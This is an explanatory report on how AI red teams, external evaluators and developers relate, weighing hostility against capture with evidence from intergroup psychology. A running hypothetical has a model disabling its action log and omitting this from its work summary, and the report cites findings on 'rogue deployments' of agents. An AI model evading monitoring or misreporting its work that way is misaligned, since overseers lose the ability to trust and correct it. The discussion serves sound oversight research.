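# Relations between AI red teams, developers and external auditors: staying critical without hostility or capture

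## Who tests frontier AI models, and what can go wrong between them and developers?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the staff who train and release the models. Other people test whether a model could do serious damage, for example by helping someone make a weapon, breaking into computer systems or deceiving the people who supervise it. These testers need the developer to give them access to the model, explain what they are looking at and sometimes pay them, but they may then have to report that the developer got something wrong.

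### The people who do the testing

Much of the testing happens inside the company, where an internal red team of employees tries to make the company's models or safeguards fail before somebody else does. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in wargames. These employees usually have secure jobs and know how the models work. But they report their findings to their own managers and may not be free to turn down an assignment, and a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from taking a concern to the public.

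Internal teams also usually test first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of developers, describes how the company's own staff test whether a model has a dangerous capability and then whether the safeguards hold. Developers choose when outsiders test and in how much depth, based on what they think is most useful, and give them only the information necessary.

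An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free model access provided by the companies. Other evaluators accept fees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

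Governments also run evaluators. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) before it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, attributes an evaluator's legitimacy to independence and freedom from conflicts of interest. In the same list of benefits, it describes the evaluator as "acting as a constructive partner" to developers. Both seem reasonable to want, but expecting them of the same people causes much of the difficulty in this field.

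An auditor's job is, in principle, narrower than an evaluator's. An auditor checks an organisation's claims or practices against a standard and reports to others who will rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides.

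Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation from inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. The arrangement is new. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. The level of access varies. Transluce is one of the four, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes less access than an employee has. It also describes a report that will be published, possibly with redactions, and given unredacted to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

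### From a failure to a decision

The relationship between testers and developers can fail through hostility, where each side assumes bad faith, withholds information and dismisses what the other says. It can also fail through capture, where testers drift towards the interests or outlook of the developer they oversee.

Suppose an external evaluator is testing an unreleased model that writes software, and in 9 of 200 trial runs the model switches off a program that logs its actions and leaves this out of its summary of the work. To interpret this, the evaluator needs context that only people inside the company have. The logging program may have crashed so often during training that switching it off was sensible, or the internal red team may have seen the same behaviour a month ago and the developers may have a fix ready.

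In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared a non-public supplement on March 6, and a small METR team could discuss it with Anthropic staff in a joint Slack channel. METR sent an itemised list of disagreements on March 25 and a full draft on April 14.

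After getting the context, the tester rates how serious the failure is. METR used three grades in that review. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant one adds meaningful uncertainty without overturning it, and a critical one probably does affect it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the lowest probability they could give for the model soon being able to stand in for an entry-level researcher was "<50%", which could mean anything from zero to 49%. METR rated this issue significant. In the invented case, the tester might also choose "significant", since nine hidden shutdowns in 200 runs weaken any claim that relies on the logs.

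The company then reads the draft for factual errors and secrets. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual mistakes, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. The METR review includes an ordinary correction of a mistake the company made. Anthropic had written that no survey participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the 16 participants had never directly answered the question, and graded the misstatement a significant issue. When METR expected Anthropic to fix the sentence, it removed the issue from an updated version of the review and explained the change in an appendix.

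Companies can usually do more than correct facts at the fact-check stage. A redaction right lets the developer remove confidential material from the public report. Anthropic had that right over METR's review, along with a general veto over publication, but it redacted nothing and allowed the review to be published. Contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025 require an assessor to get written approval before publishing.

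Finally, someone at the developer decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it as it is, and testers can only hope to influence that decision. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for models covertly working against their developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even embedded evaluation may achieve little if findings have little influence on actual decisions. One partial remedy is for the developer to answer each recommendation in writing. When outsiders reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models, the company recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

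Hostility and capture would distort this process in different ways. The table lists signs of each that someone with the drafts and correspondence could check for.

| Step | If the relationship is hostile | If the developer has captured the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers supply an outdated model; testers hunt for one embarrassing transcript | Testers skip the kind of test that caused friction last time |
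| Asking for context | Questions go to lawyers and come back late or never | Testers accept the first explanation and do not check it |
| Rating severity | Testers choose the top grade before hearing a reply; developers reject it without reading the runs | Testers lower the grade, and nobody records a new fact |
| Drafting | Developers first learn of the finding from the press | "Nine runs in 200" becomes "rare cases", at the developer's suggestion |
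| Checking and redacting | Developers cut what embarrasses them; testers treat each correction as a cover-up | Testers accept cuts without objecting and do not tell readers |
| Deciding | Managers dismiss the finding because of who made it | Managers release the model unchanged, and testers vouch for the decision |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. A severity grade that drops between draft and final version may reflect capture or a legitimate correction, and the record is what distinguishes them. METR had a good reason for removing a significant issue from its review, and it stated which fact it expected to change. A single slow reply isn't hostility either. The signs are stronger evidence when they recur across several findings, and stronger still when they always favour the same side.

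### Four relationships

Whether information flows freely between tester and developer is a separate question from whether adverse findings get reported, though people often conflate the two. In a friendly relationship, information can flow freely while adverse findings go unreported. Answering yes or no to each question gives four possible combinations.

| | Adverse findings reported | Adverse findings not reported |
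|---|---|---|
| Information flows freely | Critical cooperation | Lenient closeness |
| Information does not flow freely | Criticism from a distance | Silence |

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 argument is an example of an evaluator cooperating with a developer while still criticising its work. Anthropic supplied internal documents and answered questions, and METR still said publicly that the evidence in the company's report was inadequate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on its own tests and on months of public use without trouble. In November, it assessed a later edition of the report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

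Capture makes testers close to developers and lenient with them. Clear examples are hard to find because a lenient report leaves out the finding that would reveal the leniency. The invented tester who talks to the developers every day, understands the logging failure completely and leaves it out of the report would be one. Some real disclosures offer weak evidence of the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships affected its judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. This proves little, because any careful author drops weak claims, and a reader can't tell whether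 METR dropped equally weak claims that flattered the companies. The report was also critical of the risks it found, concluding that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Outsiders usually criticize without inside access. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, as Brundage and colleagues note. An outside tester might find a released model switching off its log, write to the company, get no reply and publish the finding. If the developers then respond that the test setup was unrealistic, they may be right, but the tester has no way to find out. Hostility between the two sides can lead to this situation, but many outside testers never asked for access and bear no grudge.

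Unannounced withdrawal is the hardest problem for outsiders to detect. In METR's pilot with the four companies, each participant could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked the pilot's direction could have left, and readers of the finished report cannot tell whether a fifth company did so.

One recent case fits the grid poorly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators extensive non-public evidence and let them freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. But it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this material could speed up other AI developers. METR was entitled to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and did. The public still has to trust METR's reasoning from the evidence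 to its conclusions, so the evaluator's independence matters more than it would if readers could see more of the evidence.

### Whom testers count as "us"

Psychologists call the group a person counts as "us" the ingroup, and a group they count as "them" an outgroup. Identification is the degree to which someone treats membership of a group as part of who they are. Two people who work for the same evaluator can identify with it to different degrees. One may see it as a job, while the other would feel criticism of the organisation as criticism of themselves.

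People also belong to several groups at once, so an evaluator might count only fellow evaluators as "us", or everyone who works on AI safety, including the safety staff of the company under review. The first view would seem to make hostility more likely and the second capture, though this is an untested guess. Secrecy might encourage the second view. Under METR's confidentiality rules, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model or which developer they are working with, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026). Those researchers may find it easier to talk through a worrying result with the developer's staff than with most of their own colleagues.

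A preliminary search found no study that measures identification among people who evaluate AI models, though one may exist. There are, however, disclosures and accusations. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. That is a fair point about appearances and about how far AI evaluation lags behind accounting, but it doesn't establish identification. A person can have friends at a company without thinking of the company as "us", and METR published its disagreement about the early warning threshold less than two months later. Another complaint concerns a shared outlook. Curi (2026),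 in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has long worried about AI.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Direct measurements are lacking, so the case for any particular arrangement has to draw on evidence from related settings. Experiments on groups are the best at establishing causes, because a researcher who assigns people to groups or conditions at random can attribute later differences in their behaviour to the assignment. But the participants are often strangers who spend an hour together with little at stake, whereas a tester and a developer may deal with each other for months, and the developer controls the tester's access. An experiment can therefore show that a bias exists and its direction, but not how large it is in an AI company.

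Studies of auditors in other industries are more realistic than experiments because they follow professionals over many years, with real money at stake. They can also identify some audit failures, because a company that later corrects its accounts reveals that its auditor missed something. Their usual weakness is that companies choose their auditors. If companies with long-serving auditors have cleaner accounts, the long service may have helped, or the auditors may have dropped clients whose accounts were messy. Applying the results to AI adds further uncertainty. Financial auditors work to settled standards and under legal duties, while Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of AI as nascent and say that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that uses non-public information.

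Accounts by AI labs and their evaluators directly cover the setting this report examines, and they are good evidence of what the rules were but much weaker evidence of how people behaved. The parties write them about themselves, often after the other side has reviewed the text, and OpenAI's sample contract treats even its own terms as confidential. Gillespie and colleagues point out that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams. Their own essay, by four Microsoft researchers, uses no dedicated empirical study or internal company information. Admissions against the author's own interest deserve more weight, so METR's remarks about its working relationships are better evidence than any company's statement that it values independence. Even so, those remarks can't show how often such a relationship changes a finding.

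## Why do testers and developers come to see each other as rivals?

Social psychologists have two main explanations for rivalry between groups. Groups may want things they cannot both have, such as a prize or a share of a budget. Or people may draw part of their self-respect from their group, and so want it to look better than others even when they gain nothing else by it. Either could explain why a developer dismisses a tester's report of nine hidden shutdowns in 200 runs. A company that picks the wrong explanation will waste its effort, for example by arranging friendlier meetings when the dispute is over a release date, or by extending the schedule when engineers resent outsiders.

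### Groups that compete for a prize

The first explanation for rivalry between groups was that their interests conflict. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) calls this realistic group conflict theory and takes its central hypothesis from Donald Campbell: "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". The best-known evidence comes from a summer camp that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in 1954 for 22 boys, aged about eleven, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys first lived as two separate groups. Staff then set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys traded insults, burned flags and raided cabins, and the hostility eased only after staff set tasks that needed both groups.

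For her book *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry went through Sherif's archive and interviewed men who had attended his camps. She describes a camp that Sherif ran in upstate New York a year before Robbers Cave and then abandoned. The boys had made friends before the staff divided them into teams. When competition failed to turn the teams against each other, staff interfered with the boys' belongings, hoping that each team would blame the other. The boys stuck together and began to suspect the adults. Perry argues that staff at Robbers Cave also encouraged the hostility Sherif hoped to observe.

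Tajfel and Turner, writing long before Perry, had the opposite impression: they remarked on how easily Sherif abolished friendships that boys had formed in the early stages of some of his field studies. There were too few camps, with only a couple of dozen boys in each, to show how often existing friendships prevent hostility in a later contest. Even after Perry's criticism, Robbers Cave shows that adults who arrange a contest with one winner can produce hostility between groups of strangers, but it is poor evidence that the contest alone was enough.

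In the early 1960s, Robert Blake and Jane Mouton ran training courses in which groups of managers each wrote a solution to the same problem and then compared it with a rival group's. The managers mostly judged their own group's solution to be better. They also tended to overestimate how well they understood the rival solution, and missed points that both solutions shared. Developers who built a safeguard and testers who built the test for it are in a similar position when they dispute severity, because each group has to judge the other's work against its own. Group loyalty could have biased the managers' judgement, but so could their desire to win, or the fact that they knew the reasons behind their own choices better than those behind the other group's.

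### Groups with nothing to compete for

In the experiments published as *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) tried to remove every influence except group membership. They divided participants into two groups at random but told them that the division was based on a trivial criterion, such as which of two painters they preferred. The participants did not interact. Each one privately filled in a booklet, awarding money to pairs of other people identified only by code number and group. Nobody could award money to themselves.

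Here is a shortened version of one allocation table. The participant chooses one column.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a member of the participant's own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Points for a member of the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total paid out | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

Column E gives both people the most points. If a participant chooses A instead, the member of their own group gets 12 fewer points but finishes 6 ahead of the other person instead of 6 behind. The other person gets 24 fewer, so the experimenter keeps 36 points that the two could have had.

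Many participants were fairer than that, and Tajfel and Turner describe fairness (column C here) as an influential strategy too. But Tajfel and colleagues found that the total payout had no significant effect on how participants divided the money. Profit for their own group had some effect, and the wish for the largest possible difference between the groups had the clearest effect. Michael Billig and Tajfel got the same results in 1973 after telling participants that the groups were random, so participants can't simply have been favouring people with similar tastes.

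Critics objected that participants discriminated because the experimenters seemed to expect it. Tajfel replied that a hint about groups could just as well have prompted people to be fair, or to get as much money as possible from the experimenters, so the readiness to compete still needed explaining. This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out that expectations matter. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments of this kind since 1970 and found some of the strongest evidence for the effect of priming norms, which means reminding people of a rule of behaviour beforehand. That is mildly encouraging for a company, because it can decide what it tells its engineers about testers.

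The bias is also fairly modest. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined studies in which people could give something up to benefit somebody else. They found a small to medium preference for the ingroup, which by the usual convention means a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person dealing with an ingroup member and one dealing with an outsider, the first would be more generous about 56 to 64 times in 100, where 50 would mean no bias. They also concluded that the gap comes from favouring the ingroup rather than from wanting to harm the outgroup. This is hard to square with column A, where the participant gives something up to keep the other side down, and it suggests that such choices are not typical of how people treat outsiders.

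Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory was an attempt to explain why people would give something up to put their own group ahead of another. Social identity, in their sense, is the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they feel they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, and they judge a group's worth by comparing it with other groups, so they want their own to come out ahead on something that matters. If it doesn't, they may leave for a group with a better reputation or try to make their current one look better.

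Outside the laboratory, rivalry takes more than a group label. Members must identify with their group, they must be able to compare it with another on something they care about, and the other group must seem worth comparing with. John Turner tested part of this on 144 male undergraduates, who worked in groups of three on a discussion that supposedly measured verbal intelligence. Arts students, who believed verbal intelligence was important for them, overrated their own group's work more than science students did. On some measures, the bias was also stronger against a similar group than against a dissimilar one.

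Testers and developers seem to meet these conditions. Both usually take pride in understanding models, and a tester who finds a new failure has understood the model better in that respect than the people who trained it. Software testers and programmers have long quarrelled on similar grounds. By the same reasoning, a red team of former model trainers should provoke more rivalry than a lawyer who reviews the company's contracts, because developers don't compare themselves with lawyers. No published study seems to have tested this prediction in an AI company.

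Social identity theory also allows for outcomes other than rivalry. Tajfel and Turner discuss low-status groups whose members accept their standing and admire the dominant group. A small evaluator that depends on a famous lab for access might come to admire the lab in the same way, which would push it towards capture. Tajfel and Turner also expect people to treat each other more as individuals when they believe they can move between the groups. A tester who might apply for a job at the lab next year has less reason to see its staff as opponents, and perhaps more reason to go easy on them.

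### The same criticism from an insider and an outsider

Testers have to criticise developers' work, and people take the same criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a fellow member. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script in which somebody either praised or criticised Australia. Readers tolerated the criticism surprisingly well when the speaker was Australian but became defensive when the speaker came from another country. The researchers found the same pattern when the group was university students. In a further experiment, they traced the difference to readers' belief that the insider's criticism was more legitimate and more constructive.

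Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether people discount foreigners' criticism because foreigners know less about the country. They varied how much experience of Australia the critic had. A foreigner who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as one who had never been there, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it no one else can* (2004). Readers reacted instead to whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive. Inexperience could hurt an Australian critic, though.

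Better arguments don't seem to help outside critics either. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, found that argument quality affected how people responded to inside critics but not to outside ones.

If these results hold in AI companies, an external evaluator can't count on winning developers over with a more careful report, and an embedded evaluator won't become welcome just by spending months inside the company. But they may not hold there, because an Australian can ignore a rude foreigner without consequence, while a developer who ignores a reproducible failure may have to account for it later. Developers can also settle part of the argument by rerunning the test.

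Perceived motives are easier to improve. Tan (2016), in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, reviews studies in which outsiders met less defensiveness when they used "we" to include both groups or admitted that their own group had a similar problem. Insiders lost their advantage when they were new or seemed weakly attached to the group, and did worse when they criticised it in public. Developers might therefore treat an internal red team as outsiders if it is new or if they suspect that its members dislike the product. Tan also produced the intergroup sensitivity effect between groups created for the experiment, based on whether people supposedly overestimated or underestimated the number of dots in a picture.

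Most of this research relies on questionnaires, and people may not act as their answers suggest. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* (2019), Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre measured how people used limited time. They gave 118 University of Wyoming students a total of five minutes to answer a comment about the lack of culture and diversity among Wyoming students and then solve as many anagrams as they could.

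| | Comment from a Wyoming student | Comment from a student at a rival university |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on the reply | 90 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Average number of anagrams solved | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Share who criticised the commenter | 3% | 21% |

Students in the two conditions disagreed with the comment about equally, but its source affected how long they argued and whether they attacked the critic. The pooled effect on reply time across five experiments was 0.36 standard deviations. In an AI lab, the same tendency might lead developers to spend a week rebutting a finding they could have fixed in two days. *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) found across five more experiments that participants accepted a cost to punish outside critics.

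### Insulted members or broken manners?

Later replications confirm that the effect exists but cast doubt on the usual explanation, which is that an outsider's criticism threatens the group's reputation and its members defend it. If that were the reason, people who belong to neither group should not mind the criticism. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judged most of the classic studies too small and ran a larger, preregistered one. They found the effect among members of the criticised group and an even larger effect among uninvolved bystanders. This looks more like a general rule of manners that people may criticise their own group but not other groups.

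Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, found that the same rule held in a heated dispute. In one experiment, 808 ethnic Dutch people read about a man with either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name who had put up a poster calling either the Dutch or refugees "the problem". On a seven-point scale, agreement with the poster averaged 3.48 when the man seemed to blame his own group and 2.94 when he seemed to blame the other. Readers agreed less with a fellow Dutchman when he blamed refugees than when he blamed the Dutch, which is hard to explain as ingroup loyalty.

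But manners do not fully explain why people reject outside criticism. Thürmer and McCrea (2025), in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism*, tested 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. In all three countries, participants rejected outside criticism of their own nation more than the same criticism from within. Bystanders objected to criticism between other groups in Canada and Japan, but not in China. Few evaluation reports contain comments as crude as those in the study, one of which called a whole nation "dim-witted". Earlier studies typically found gaps of 0.6 to 1 standard deviation on questionnaires, but the behavioural result that Thürmer and McCrea cite was about 0.27.

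It matters to testers which account is right, because a rule of manners can have exceptions. People who dislike unsolicited criticism from strangers still accept criticism from a driving examiner. The critics in these experiments gave their opinions unasked, whereas an evaluator usually has an agreement with the developer to look for faults. If the effect comes from manners, a company could avoid much of it by commissioning the report openly and explaining why to its engineers beforehand. If developers feel that the report insults their team, these steps will help much less, and some may resent the managers who arranged it.

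Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked 202 working people to recall times when someone other than their boss had criticised them. The outside critics they remembered came most often from other teams or departments. In this study and a second one, people thought less badly of the critic when the criticism concerned their competence rather than their morality, and they more often said that they had changed their behaviour. This held for inside and outside critics alike. Memories are weak evidence here, because a colleague who accuses someone of dishonesty may have disliked them to begin with. Still, a tester can often choose between writing "the monitor missed nine shutdowns" and "the team hid nine shutdowns", and only the first is about competence, though it would be false if the company really had misled people.

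Criticism from insiders isn't always easier to take. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, a later study, describes an experiment in which the criticism concerned the participants themselves rather than their group. Participants reacted more emotionally and defensively when the criticism came from their ingroup, possibly because people care more about what their own side thinks of them. An internal red team that names the engineer responsible for a bad safeguard may hurt that engineer more than any outside evaluator could.

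### Release dates, workload and blame

Even if all of this is true, it may explain few of the quarrels in AI companies, because testers and developers also want different things. Suppose that the report of nine hidden shutdowns arrives ten days before release. The developers have promised the date to their managers, and they will have to retrain the model or rebuild the logging. A false alarm would slightly hurt the tester's reputation, but it would take up several weeks of the developers' time. If the tester rates the failure as minor and the model later does damage, people will ask the tester why. So their jobs give the tester a reason to rate the failure as severe and the developers a reason to rate it as minor, even if they respect each other completely.

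Tajfel and Turner offered their theory as a supplement to the older one, and noted that competition over interests and competition over standing usually occur together in real life. Conflicting interests also strengthen people's attachment to their own group. A quarrel over a release date could therefore become a quarrel between testers and developers as groups, and continue after the date has passed.

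Self-interest can also restrain group loyalty. In one of their later experiments, Thürmer and colleagues gave students a ticket in a lottery for a $30 gift card for each anagram they solved. The extra time students spent answering the outsider fell from 39 seconds to 9, and the remaining 9-second difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect still held when all five experiments were pooled. A developer who benefits from fixing a failure quickly might likewise spend less time disputing it.

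### Observations that would separate the two explanations

Public cases rarely show why developers and testers treat each other as they do. Anthropic allowed METR to publish a critical review that Anthropic had the right to veto. Its staff may have thought of METR's researchers as colleagues in the same cause, or managers may have judged that a veto would look worse than the criticism. Changing one factor at a time would give better evidence.

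| What changes | Prediction from interests | Prediction from identity |
|---|---|---|
| The internal red team sends the finding instead of an external evaluator, with the same consequences and the same secrecy | Developers respond in the same way | Developers accept it more readily |
| The finding arrives two months before release instead of two days | Resistance falls sharply | Resistance stays about the same |
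| The finding saves work, for instance by showing that a planned safeguard is useless | Developers welcome it from anyone | Developers still bristle if an outsider sends it |
| A developer transfers to the red team | Severity grades change along with the job | Severity grades change slowly, as loyalties do |

A company could test the first of these cheaply by removing the names from a batch of findings, labelling each one at random as internal or external, and asking developers to grade them before learning who wrote them. The findings would have to stay private, because an external report that may become public threatens developers' interests as well as their pride. Developers might also recognise a team by its writing style, so a null result should be interpreted cautiously.

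Disputes over a report's text may also suggest whether interests or identity dominates. If interests dominate, the two sides should argue over the few sentences that could delay the release and let the rest pass. A developer would contest the word "significant" and ignore an unflattering remark about the quality of the documentation. If identity dominates, that remark could start a fight too, and developers would question the tester's credentials or motives as much as the nine runs. Identity could also affect what the tester reports. Suppose the company's own red team had found the logging failure a month earlier. Saying so would help readers without making the external evaluator's report less accurate, but it would take away the evaluator's lead, and an evaluator concerned with standing would be tempted to leave it out. That omission is the closest equivalent in a report to choosing 7 and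 1 over 19 and 25. It wouldn't prove that identity was the motive, because an evaluator that wins funding through original discoveries also has a material reason to leave it out.

The losers' reaction is another clue to whether a contest was over material rewards or standing. Tajfel and Turner expect a group that loses a contest over material rewards to resent the winner, whereas a group that loses a contest over standing may accept the result if it sees the contest as fair and its terms as legitimate. So if developers stay angry after a review they call fair, they are probably angry about the delay.

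When developers' resistance rises as the release date approaches, present evidence suggests that a manager should first suspect conflicting interests rather than group identity. Group membership had only modest effects on behaviour in these experiments, and in one of them the chance to win a gift card shrank the effect. A delayed release costs a company far more than a gift card. Identity is the better explanation when developers resist criticism that barely affects their interests, or when they accept a criticism from a colleague after rejecting the same one from an outsider.

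## Does working together reduce hostility without silencing criticism?

Developers who distrust an evaluator may trust it more once they have worked with its staff. A company could seat evaluators near its engineers, or have them investigate failures together. Social scientists were already arguing about this kind of remedy in the 1930s. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, recounts that some writers expected contact between races to breed "suspicion, fear, resentment, disturbance, and at times open conflict", while others thought that isolation let prejudice grow. A further worry with evaluators is that adverse findings could disappear along with the hostility.

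### Allport's four conditions

Most research on the subject starts from the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He argued that contact between groups should reduce prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, pursue common goals, cooperate to reach them, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. Structured contact is planned interaction that tries to meet such conditions.

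Support from authority is the easiest condition for a developer to meet. An executive can tell engineers that answering the evaluator's questions is part of their job and give them time to do it.

Evaluators and developers can cooperate on part of the work. With the nine hidden shutdowns, for example, they could together rerun the trials, read the transcripts and check whether the logging program had been crashing. But the evaluator has to decide alone how serious the failure is, since readers would learn little from a severity grade that the developers helped choose.

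Developers and evaluators share some goals. Neither wants a model that does serious damage to be released, and both want to know why the log went off. Developers also want to release on time, which is not the evaluators' concern.

Equal status is the hardest of Allport's conditions to meet. The developer owns the model, decides what the evaluator sees and can often cut or block the evaluator's publications. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI seeking significant control over these publications because they worried about trade secrets. The worry may be sincere, but an evaluator that needs permission to publish still isn't an equal. Allport meant status within the situation, so a company could narrow the gap by letting evaluators call meetings, request raw data and put objections on the record, but some gap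 will remain as long as the company is free to end the relationship.

### From surveys to randomised trials

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 713 independent samples from 515 studies, covering about a quarter of a million people in 38 countries. In 94% of the studies, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21. If both follow a bell curve, about 57 in 100 people with above-average contact have below-average prejudice, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

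Contact was more strongly linked to lower prejudice in programmes designed to meet Allport's four conditions, with an average correlation of about −0.29 against −0.20 for the other samples. But contact usually went with less prejudice even without the conditions, so they seem helpful but not essential, which is encouraging for evaluators, who can't meet all four.

Most of these studies were surveys, and people who dislike a group tend to avoid it, which would produce a correlation even if contact did nothing. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their result. The more rigorous experiments gave a stronger average correlation, −0.33, equivalent to a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between people who had contact and people who did not.

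Later trials gave less impressive results. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, found 27 studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the outcome at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but they called their results "much more equivocal" than Pettigrew and Tropp's. Only 11 of the studies dealt with contact across racial or ethnic lines. The effects in those 11 were substantially weaker, and none of them covered people over 25. Hardly anyone had varied Allport's conditions systematically, so most of what is known about the conditions still comes from comparing −0.29 with −0.20, across programmes that differed in many other ways.

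Even if working together reliably reduced prejudice, that would not show whether testers remain willing to criticize developers. These studies measured whether people liked or trusted the other group, but almost never whether they would still report its faults.

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) measured how people behaved after a war. The Christian players had fled the Islamic State, the armed group that took over much of northern Iraq in 2014. According to J-PAL's *Improving tolerance through soccer*, research staff recruited 42 Christian teams for a two-month league. Mousa randomly assigned some teams to add Muslim players and others to add more Christians.

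Christians with Muslim teammates became friendlier towards Muslims in the league, including those on other teams. In Mousa's working paper, *Creating Coexistence*, they were 16 percentage points more likely than other Christians to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award, and 34 points more likely to train with Muslims six months later. They were also 12 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. The published article reports little change outside football. Players with Muslim teammates were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims did not change consistently.

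If the same is true in AI companies, developers who spend months with three evaluators may come to trust those three, and perhaps others on the same project, but remain suspicious of outside evaluation in general. When the three leave, their successors would have to earn the developers' trust themselves.

The number of people an evaluator meets at the developer may also matter. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* summarises a field experiment in India by Anujit Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), which compared brief contact with many members of another group to sustained contact with one. Meeting many people corrected false beliefs about the group, while getting to know one person built social and economic ties. Neither effect extended fully to the rest of the group. An evaluator mainly needs accurate beliefs about the developer, and close ties risk capture. By that reasoning,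 short conversations with a dozen engineers would be safer than a long partnership with one liaison, though the evaluator would probably learn less about hard technical questions.

### Teammates and opponents

The players in Mousa's study were all on the same team as the people they were getting to know. A tester tries to make the developers' work fail, which is closer to playing against them.

In *Types of Contact*, Matt Lowe (2021) compared contact between teammates with contact between opponents. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in rural India, randomly assigned 800 of them to play in cricket leagues and kept the rest as a control group. Some teams were single-caste and others were mixed, so players differed in how many teammates they had from other castes. Lowe also assigned opponents at random, so players differed in how often they faced men from other castes.

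Playing alongside men from other castes led to more friendships across caste and less favouritism towards a player's own caste. It also made players more efficient in a trading exercise where they could gain by dealing across caste lines. Playing against men from other castes generally reduced both cross-caste interaction and trading efficiency. Since both groups met, talked and followed the same rules, exposure alone can't explain the results.

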